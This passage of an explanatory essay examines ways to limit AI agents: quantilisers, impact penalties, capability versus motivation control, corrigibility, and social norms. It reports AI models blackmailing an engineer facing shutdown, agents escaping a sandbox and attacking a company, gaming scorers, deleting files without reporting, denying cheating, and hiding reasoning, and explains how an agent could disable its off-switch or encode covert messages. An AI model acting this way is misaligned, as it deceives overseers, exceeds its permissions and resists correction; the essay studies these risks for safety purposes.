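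Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple simulations. In one, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning, so the learner made it fall over. The third was a pinball game in which the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept scoring. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing, and did better than the ordinary learners in all three.

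Carey's quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. A quantiliser that used the best 1% of recordings clearly beat imitation at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilisers had only a few hundred or a few thousand recordings to learn from and could only approximate the ideal rule, so the experiments show that the idea can work but not that designers can rely on the guarantee.

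For small numbers of bits, a designer can approximate a quantiliser by drawing samples and keeping the best, as the engineer did with random switch settings. Training an agent that searches efficiently and still respects the limit is harder. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem.

### Penalties for impact

A designer can also let an agent search as hard as it likes but charge it for changing the world. The agent then maximises

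task reward − λ × impact,

where λ is the price of impact. If λ is too low, the agent accepts the charge and does what it would have done anyway. If λ is too high, it does nothing.

*Low impact agency* (2023) shows that two of the main measures of impact have the same general form:

impact = Σ w(r) × f(V(r, baseline) − V(r, actual)).

Here r is some other goal the agent might have had, w(r) is its weight, and V is how well the agent could pursue that goal from a given situation. In relative reachability, each goal is to reach one possible state of the world, and f counts only losses in V. In attainable utility, the kind of penalty Turner proposed, f counts gains as well.

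If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Relative reachability therefore penalises the robot, and attainable utility does too if the other goals involve the vase. If the robot instead picks up a master key, it gains options and loses none. Only attainable utility penalises this, so it is the more useful measure for containing an agent's power.

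Both measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can give the agent a bad incentive. Using the starting state as the baseline penalises the robot for changes that other people make. If an office worker's lunch is in the fridge when the robot starts, the robot has a reason to stop her from eating it.

The designer could compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces this baseline to a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. The baseline allows the office worker to eat her lunch, but it can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, a behaviour researchers call offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for putting out a house fire. Without the robot, the house would have burned down, so once it has its reward, the robot can reduce its measured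 impact by setting the house alight again.

Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking everything the agent has already done as given. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares all three baselines in small simulated worlds and reports that the stepwise one removes the incentive to offset. But sometimes we want an agent to undo what it has done. If a robot has left a tap running, turning it off departs from doing nothing, so the robot may be penalised for preventing a flood.

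An impact penalty also applies to effects people want, such as curing a common disease, and a penalty low enough to permit the cure might permit other enormous changes too. The designer could exempt the cure's intended effects, but would then have to specify them, which brings back the difficulty of writing a good objective.

### When an objective contains too few bits

Designers wouldn't need any of these methods if they could write an objective that was safe to pursue at full strength. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) gives conditions under which they almost certainly can't. A consequentialist objective scores an agent only on the outcome, not on how it got there.

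In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward function, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. She can't write all of it down, so she gives the agent a proxy based on a limited number of bits of information, before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

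The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two ways of acting in ignorance. An agent with an uninformed policy knows nothing about its environment or about what the designer wants. The paper's example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The robot is useless but harmless, so the world stays about as good as it is now. The paper calls the value of this outcome the contemporary value.

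The other possibility is a superintelligent robot that perfectly maximises an arbitrary reward function and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The value of that outcome, called the primordial value, is close to zero because most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing. An outcome is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

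A shopping example shows why a capable agent is dangerous here. Suppose a woman with severe allergies sends a friend to buy the highest-ranked food in stock from a list of every food in the world, but she has checked only the top ten for allergens. If each food has one chance in 1,000 of being in stock, the shop has only about a 1% chance of stocking any of those ten. A friend who follows the list perfectly will almost always bring back something she hasn't checked. To be reasonably safe, she would need to check thousands of foods. A friend who can't find the shop will bring back nothing, which is disappointing but harmless.

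The first theorem turns this into a minimum number of bits. If the agent's result is to stay above the threshold, then

bits in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The designer must list roughly 1/p safe outcomes as alternatives. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, the first with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the second with a probability slightly above the primordial value.

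Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the other probability is 0.001, which makes D about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The theorem is therefore alarming only if safe outcomes are much rarer than one in a million or each outcome is much harder to attain.

The paper argues that both are true of realistic agents. It describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and whose proxy counts power cuts and failed simulation tests. Most cuts happen because the system shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce cuts, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This makes a serious blackout much more likely. An agent that typed at random would be very unlikely to get a code change accepted.

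D depends on how hard it is to pick out some safe outcome, not on how long it takes to write one down. A full record of everything such an agent might observe could take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives, but an estimate of D based on these figures seems too high. If one record in 1,000 is safe, 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however long each record is.

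The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like this. Someone who objects to being poisoned on Monday will probably object on Tuesday too, and a short rule against poisoning covers very many outcomes. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, but each group's value is still independent of the others. The paper argues that grouping wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes are usually attainable in the same circumstances. This argument doesn't cover rules that apply across groups, which people normally use to give instructions.

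The model also fixes the proxy in advance. The paper suggests that the agent could instead keep learning what the designer wants by asking questions and receiving feedback, but leaves open when this would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so the system may not be explicitly maximising anything when people use it. The theorems are therefore a strong warning about perfect maximisers with fixed goals, but they don't predict what current AI systems will do.

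### Just enough pressure

The third theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. The agent now maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the base policies,

where the base policies are the best uninformed ones. This time λ measures optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent picks a base policy at random and gets the contemporary value. The theorem holds that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some pressure above zero with which the agent does better than that. The only condition is that some of the base policies could turn out better than others.

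The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, so optimising slightly for the proxy also slightly raises the true reward, on average.

The proof shows only that some gain exists, and that gain could be tiny. Suppose the true reward has a weight of 0.01 in the proxy, the pressure is 0.1, and the variance in the true value of the base policies is 0.04. The gain is then roughly 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.00004, on a scale from −1 to 1. Real proxies also tend to have systematic errors, as the hotel's review score does. The theorem doesn't help a designer find the right pressure either. The experiments on reward models are better evidence that moderate optimisation can be worthwhile, because the gold score rose substantially before it fell.

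### Would a mild agent be useful enough?

The cap on a quantiliser limits its chance of doing wonderful things as well as terrible ones. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a 10-bit quantiliser based on them has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

But many valuable achievements aren't that improbable. If the earlier supposition about HAWK is right, expert reviewers had about one chance in 420 of finding the attack in any 60 hours. A quantiliser that chose from the best 1/1,024 of their possible efforts would find it every time, provided it had an accurate model of the reviewers and could recognise a working attack. Mild optimisation suits tasks that people occasionally do very well and almost never do disastrously.

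Owners may not be content with that. *Embedded Agency* warns that making a quantiliser optimise harder seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. If the hotel manager moved from q = 1/10 to q = 1/100, they would see the average review score rise slightly, from 8.02 to 8.2, but the true value would fall from 6.9 to −2.8.

### Do mild choices add up?

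MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Even if each day's 0.1% risk is independent of the others, the risk over a year is about 31%.

The problem is worse when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a program decides each night whether to leave a porch light on, and its base distribution gives each option a probability of 1/2. Choosing the better option each night applies only one bit of optimisation. But over 1,000 nights, the program can use the light to encode any 1,000-bit message, including instructions to an accomplice. The chance that the base distribution would produce that particular message is 1 in 2^1,000.

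The designer could restore the bound by applying q once to the whole sequence of decisions. The agent would then choose among complete plans for the year, and a budget of 10 bits would leave it less than 0.03 bits a day. To get useful work from the agent, the designer would probably have to treat some decisions as separate and accept the risk that their effects combine.

### Would a mild agent build a stronger one?

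A satisficer might decide that building a maximiser is the easiest way to get a good enough result. MIRI argues that a quantiliser is less likely to do this, because building a maximiser would be bizarre under most base distributions. For example, a quantiliser whose base distribution is the behaviour of hotel managers would rarely consider it.

The argument is weaker for agents that do AI research. If engineers start training a powerful optimiser on one working day in 500, a 10-bit quantiliser based on those engineers could do so every day. The base distribution also has to come from people or some other trusted source. When Turner and Tadepalli apply their results on power-seeking to quantilisers, they use a base distribution that gives every option the same probability, so building a maximiser or seizing a power station is as likely as making tea.

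*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. An impact penalty may fail in a similar way. If an agent builds an assistant that pursues the same task without taking orders, the agent's own ability to achieve other goals may hardly change, so the penalty could be small however powerful the assistant is. To make the limit last, the designer would have to apply it to anything the agent builds.

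## Must the agent's motivation be controlled as well?

Limits on resources, output and search restrict what an agent can do. People could also try to influence what it wants. A prison governor restricts a safe-breaker's abilities by keeping drills away from her. If the chaplain persuades her to give up crime, her access to drills no longer matters much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called these two approaches capability control and motivation selection.

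### Two kinds of control

Bostrom divides capability control into four methods. Boxing closes off the agent's channels to the outside world, and stunting limits its abilities or its access to information. Incentives make cooperation the agent's best option, and tripwires shut it down if a test detects signs of danger.

*Motivation selection method*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways to influence what an AI wants. Direct specification means writing down its goals or rules. Domesticity means giving it modest goals with a narrow scope. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out what is good. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a person's, and makes it more capable. A quantiliser doesn't fit neatly into either list, because its designer limits how hard it optimises by changing how it chooses.

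AI developers, like employers, may rely on agents whose aims differ from their own. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on control, developers can't solve this problem by observing how the AI behaves. An agent with bad goals and good judgement would behave well for as long as people could stop it, so its behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what it would do if it were strong. A discussion of Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies adds that either kind of control would need to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards the AI might have too great an advantage for anyone to impose it.

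An agent's motivation may need separate attention because capable agents might not always want good things, as Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. Exceptions include agents too simple to represent a complicated goal. Yudkowsky's imaginary paperclip machine is an extreme example of what the thesis allows.

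*The domain of orthogonality* objects that many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible if moral truths were self-motivating. On that view, nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being at least somewhat inclined to avoid it. But such truths would protect us only if they exist, the agent discovers them, and the inclination outweighs its other goals. Swindlers often seem to know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

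The thesis means we can't infer an agent's goals from its abilities, so we need separate evidence about its motivation. It doesn't predict which goals developers will produce.

### Four cases

Suppose a company with £10 million in the bank lets a program pay its bills. The company can give the program access to the whole account or limit it to spending £100 a day.

| | Program wants what the company wants | Program wants something else |
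|---|---|---|
| Capped | Pays for stationery, and a mistake costs at most £100 a day | Can steal at most £100 a day |
| Uncapped | Pays every supplier, but a mistake or a forged invoice could cost millions | Can steal £10 million |

A cap on the agent's optimisation power is useful even when the agent is well motivated, because it limits the damage from honest mistakes. The builder who demolished the wrong house meant no harm, but would have done less damage with a smaller hammer. Motivation still matters under a cap, since a capped program could leak the company's accounts if it were dishonest.

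The cap greatly reduces how much the company has to trust the program. Suppose the program has a 1% chance each day of stealing all it can. The expected loss that day is £1 with the cap and £100,000 without it. To bring the uncapped loss down to £1, the company would have to reduce the chance of theft to one in 10 million. If its only evidence of having done so were a record of honest days, it would need about 30 million of them, because n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

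### The case for relying on limits

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applies similar reasoning to AI takeover in *Option control*. If an AI has no option that would lead to takeover with more than a trivial probability, its motivation is irrelevant to whether it takes over. Its motivation would still matter for getting good work out of it, because an agent that can't escape can still do its job badly on purpose.

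A limit on an agent's optimisation power works whatever the agent's motives are, including motives nobody has thought to test for, and it is usually easier to check than a motive.

But the argument depends on what the agent could bring about, which may be much more than it currently holds. For example, an agent that has only a 50-bit password could use it to control a factory. For a weak agent in simple surroundings, people can list the dangerous options and remove them. Carlsmith notes that discussions of superintelligence often assume nobody could do this, because a superintelligence would find options that people had missed.

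### How limits fail

A limit is more likely to fail if the agent has a reason to get past it. The agent may have a reason even if it doesn't mind being confined, because more resources or information would help with many goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, so their goal seems to have been a better score.

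This danger depends heavily on the agent's strength. Suppose one random attempt in a billion gets past a barrier, so that beating it takes about 30 bits of optimisation. An agent that can make only 1,000 random attempts has about one chance in a million of getting past it. But an agent that can test each part of an attack separately, as the engineer tested her switches, may need only about 30 attempts.

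A limit also has to hold every time. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for a year, and each has one chance in 10,000 of escaping on any day, the company should expect about 36 escapes. To keep the chance of even one escape below 1%, it would have to reduce each copy's daily risk to about one in 36 million. This assumes the copies' chances are independent. If the same flaw affects them all, an escape in any given year may be less likely, but many copies could get out together. Repetition makes escape more likely for weak agents too, though a weak agent can do less once it is out.

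Some arguments against relying on limits concern the useful work they prevent. If a spending cap stops a program from paying the company's rent, the company will be tempted to raise the cap, even if the cap works perfectly. This isn't a problem for every job, since a spell-checker, for example, needs no money. For other jobs, the useful ability is also the dangerous one. A program that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help to repair the flaw or to rob the bank. A limit strict enough to prevent the robbery would also prevent the repair, so the bank has to rely on the program's motivation or have somebody check everything it does.

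Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that limits its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. That would be true even if the first company's agents were weak and had excellent motives.

Developers already disagree about how to weigh these risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is better evidence of the disagreement than of how often containment fails.

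An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This seems right. Keeping a model inside a company stops outsiders from misusing it, but the company's own computers, code and research are the resources an agent with bad motives would find most useful.

### An agent that accepts correction

Every other limit would be easier to maintain if the agent were corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, restrict it and shut it down, even if this prevents it from achieving its other goals. The limits then wouldn't have to withstand an agent determined to get around them. Similarly, anybody fit could climb over a railway station's ticket barriers, but most passengers buy tickets.

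In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) asked that an agent not only accept correction but also avoid deceiving or manipulating the people who oversee it, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure that any agent it builds will accept correction too.

It is surprisingly hard to write down a goal that makes an agent let its owner switch it off. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from finishing a job and 0 if its owner switches it off first, and there is a 20% chance that she will. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 8. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1 but guarantees that it finishes the job, it gets 9, so it disables the switch.

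The designer might give the agent some utility for being switched off. If the job is worth about 10 and she sets this utility at 12, the agent will do better by provoking its owner into switching it off. If she sets it at 10, the agent will leave the switch alone. But if the job turns out to be worth 20, leaving the switch alone gives an expected utility of 18 and disabling it gives 19, so the agent will disable it.

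Armstrong suggested continually adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always equals what the agent expects to get by carrying on. The agent then gains nothing by pressing or blocking the switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch in working order. If checking the wiring lowers its utility by even 0.1, it won't check. It also has no reason to fit a switch to any agent it builds.

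A different approach makes the agent uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and she knows which. If the agent goes ahead, the expected result is 0. If it asks first, she will stop the plan if it is bad, and the expected result is 5. The agent therefore has a reason to let her decide. But suppose it later becomes 99% sure that the plan is good and believes that she misjudges plans 5% of the time. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 and asking only about 9.4, so the agent stops asking. She then can't stop the plan even if the agent's confidence is misplaced, which is when she most needs to be able to.

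Manipulation is another difficulty, because anything the agent tells its owner could affect whether she switches it off. For example, a bookkeeping program makes shutdown more likely if it reports its own errors than if it stays silent about them. The designer therefore has to distinguish fair influence from unfair influence, which people already find hard when dealing with salesmen. The designer also has to specify whose corrections count, so that the agent doesn't obey a thief who reaches the controls.

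### What training has changed

Developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards rather than writing its motives by hand, then study how it behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train one kind of misconduct out of its models.

In the best-known test, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it. It also learns that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. A shorter Anthropic post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the exercise was meant to produce vivid results for policymakers. The 96% figure therefore describes the model's behaviour in a contrived story where blackmail was an obvious move, and isn't an estimate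 of how often it would blackmail people in ordinary use.

Kutasov and colleagues gave the older model Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured its average rate of misconduct across three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
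| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect by themselves, even though the dilemmas closely resembled the tests. To produce examples with reasons, the researchers instructed the model writing them to think about ethics, be open and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training Sonnet 4 on the reasoning.

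Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas, even though the user had to make the choice in the advice. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

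In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Tests on a smaller model suggested that the benefits of such training last through later reinforcement learning.

After the advice training, one model considered blackmailing the engineer and decided against it. It reasoned that the company had approved the wipe through a legitimate process and that an AI should accept such decisions even when it disagrees. This looks a lot like corrigibility, but the model complied partly because it judged the process legitimate. We can't tell from this example what it would do if it judged the process illegitimate.

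Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could hide a problem, because it improved the test score without improving the results of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The model trained on advice also did better in the audit.

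By December, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was still cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over to very different situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on this.

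The same doubt applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude looked for ways to train better behaviour into other models. Claude tackled ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and found training methods that improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. This is encouraging because it makes the search for remedies much easier, but Sonnet 4.5 also had a better score on a known test.

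### How often do models cheat?

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

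OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a developer's choices probably have a large effect on how its agents behave.

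Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of jobs, an agent that did 1,000 jobs a day would cheat about eight times a day. A company could tolerate this for most office work if it did some checking, but not for work where any lapse could cause a disaster.

More capable models don't reliably behave better or worse, so developers have to test each new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its protective filters switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

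An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

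The effect carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

A good result for one agent working alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how a thousand of them will behave together. The experiments also suggest that restricting what agents can see of one another's work may prevent bad conduct from spreading, which is a use for limits that has little to do with an agent's power.

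### Limits while motives are uncertain

All these tests measure conduct, so people have to infer the motivation behind it. Asking the agent isn't enough to establish its motivation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's researchers have tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but don't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Steinhardt (2026),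 in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a separate AI to answer questions about a model, including whether it has an objective it wouldn't reveal, but this is still a research plan.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned. He said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about future models.

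This uncertainty is a good reason to keep limits even if motivation matters more in the long run. Limits give researchers time to find out what an agent wants, and they reduce the harm if researchers get it wrong. But limits and motivation can fail together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A mistake in the test setup had given the models internet access. The company blamed this security failure, and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If the environment had been sealed or the models had been more scrupulous, the break-ins would probably not have happened.

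In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The only protection for real targets was the model's own restraint, which was insufficient.

Two safeguards are often much better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's motives are bad and a 1% chance that the limits fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. They usually aren't, because an agent with bad motives may cause the limits to fail. If it could get past them half the time, the combined risk would be one in 200. The company therefore needs to know how often the limits fail when an agent is trying to beat them, which it can't learn by watching one that makes no attempt.

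### When are limits no longer enough?

A cap on an agent's total optimisation power is a poor way to find this point. Suppose an agent wants a national power cut more than anything else, and the default chance of one in the coming week is one in a million. Causing one would score about 20 bits. Even if people could hold the agent's expected score to one bit, the agent could still have a 5% chance of causing the power cut, because 5% of 20 bits is one bit.

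Limits alone are enough as long as the agent would have an acceptably low probability of causing the outcome people fear, even if it wanted that outcome and used everything it could obtain. That probability doesn't depend on the agent's actual goals, so a weak agent needn't be trustworthy.

A more powerful agent may pass this point by finding a way around its limits. An agent may also pass it without becoming more capable, if its owner raises a cap to get more work out of it. People may have to start relying on motivation even sooner, because a test can miss an ability, as one could have missed Claude's attack on the weakened AES cipher.

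Beyond that point, the trust required depends on how much harm the agent could do. If it would have a 10% chance of causing a power cut by trying, and people will accept an added risk of one in a million, they need to be confident that the chance of its trying is below one in 100,000. That is 800 times lower than the rate at which the best-behaved model in Gray Swan's tests cheated. A model that cheats on an office task may be far less likely to sabotage a power grid, but 25 scenarios can't establish a rate anywhere near one in 100,000. For an agent with that much power over the grid, the owner would have to restore a tighter limit or find much better evidence about its motivation.

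## How far can social norms hold a technology back?

People and organisations are agents too, but nobody can retrain a company's directors the way Anthropic retrained Claude. Social norms keep most people and organisations in check from day to day. Keeping them in check gets harder as technology improves, because new tools give people more resources and let them use those resources more efficiently.

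*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) discusses the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Only a state could afford to build a nuclear bomb, but Joy thought one person with cheap equipment might be able to release a virus that copied itself around the world.

Norms have kept most people's power tolerable partly because few people have much more of it than their neighbours, and everyone needs other people's help. Suppose a village miller cheats his customers. He can take only a little flour from each, and if the baker and the blacksmith stop dealing with him, he will soon run out of bread and horseshoes. If he owned a machine that made everything he needed, he could ignore them. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay on technological determinism, makes a similar point about governments. If rulers no longer needed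 their citizens' work, the citizens would have to rely on the rulers' kindness or on whatever other power they still had. The essay considers neither reliable.

### How a norm works

The strongest norms stop people from even considering an action. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of Victorian dress. Many people find it more attractive than modern clothes, but hardly anyone wears it in the street, because it isn't customary.

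A weaker norm makes the action expensive. Suppose a clinic could earn £2 million from a forbidden procedure but would lose £10 million in business if its patients found out. On average, the procedure loses money if the chance of exposure is above one in five. Colleagues who are willing to report the clinic raise that chance, and patients who are willing to leave raise the loss.

Institutions can create much stronger deterrents. A medical council can strike a doctor off, and an insurer can refuse to cover the operation. Funders matter most in research, because few scientists can pay for their own laboratories. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf discusses a short story from 1998 in which university biologists secretly clone a child. He points out that real biologists would have to lie to the board that reviews research on people and falsify their annual reports. The university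 could sack the whole team, and its junior members would never find another job, so it would be hard to get a dozen people to keep the secret.

Norms can also become law. In 1972, Americans learned that government researchers had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years later, Congress passed the act that set up the modern system of review boards. The norm against breaking a law often deters more than the official penalty, since a company can pay a fine more easily than it can win back its reputation.

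Grace notes that people sometimes punish those who fail to condemn an offender, so others join in the condemnation to protect themselves. A norm enforced this way could survive even if only a few people accepted the reasons for it, though it might collapse quickly once people discovered how few did.

### What a norm needs

Social norms can hold a technology back only if other people can find out what someone has done. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret for years. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, gives this as its best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thought it could get away with it.

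For social norms to work, the offender also has to care about their standing. A young biologist who needs references and grants has far more to lose than a retired millionaire, and some people enjoy being outcasts.

Finally, for norms to hold a technology back, people need to roughly agree on what is harmful. Building nuclear power stations is much more acceptable in France than in Italy, which has banned them. AI Impacts suggests that scientists' norms may have more influence across borders, because scientific communities span many countries. But a researcher whose own country admires the work may not mind what foreigners think.

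### Valuable technologies that people didn't pursue

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collected cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, then answered a standard set of questions about each promising one.

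Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and Rick Korzekwa wrote up the lessons. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake.

| Technology | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grows into national politics |
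| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid-19 | Review boards are cautious |

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. It attributes the delay partly to the incentives of review boards. If a volunteer dies, people blame the board that approved the trial, but nobody blames a board for the patients who die waiting for a vaccine.

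The study mainly finds that norms work best when they support enforceable regulation. Korzekwa expects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would have lost its standing in medicine and possibly gone out of business. The regulations define what counts as a breach, but much of the deterrent seems to come from norms.

Nuclear power shows why it can be hard to tell whether a norm or the cost held a technology back. AI Impacts says that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build, and that public opposition helped to produce the regulations. Over time, opposition also keeps costs high by limiting construction, because engineers learn to build things cheaply by building a lot of them. Suppose each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%. After ten doublings, the cost falls to 11% of the original. If protests stop construction after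 two doublings, it stays at 64%, and the technology looks uneconomic partly because of the protests.

AI Impacts warns that norms have limited power and are not always good for society. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken". If he is right, nuclear power is evidence that norms can be powerful even when they are unwise.

His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have. The large sums in the table are mostly benefits to the public, which a company may pass up even without a norm to stop it. The selection of cases is another weakness, because the researchers looked for technologies that people had resisted. The study can therefore show that resistance happens, but not how often it succeeds.

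### A pause in genetic engineering

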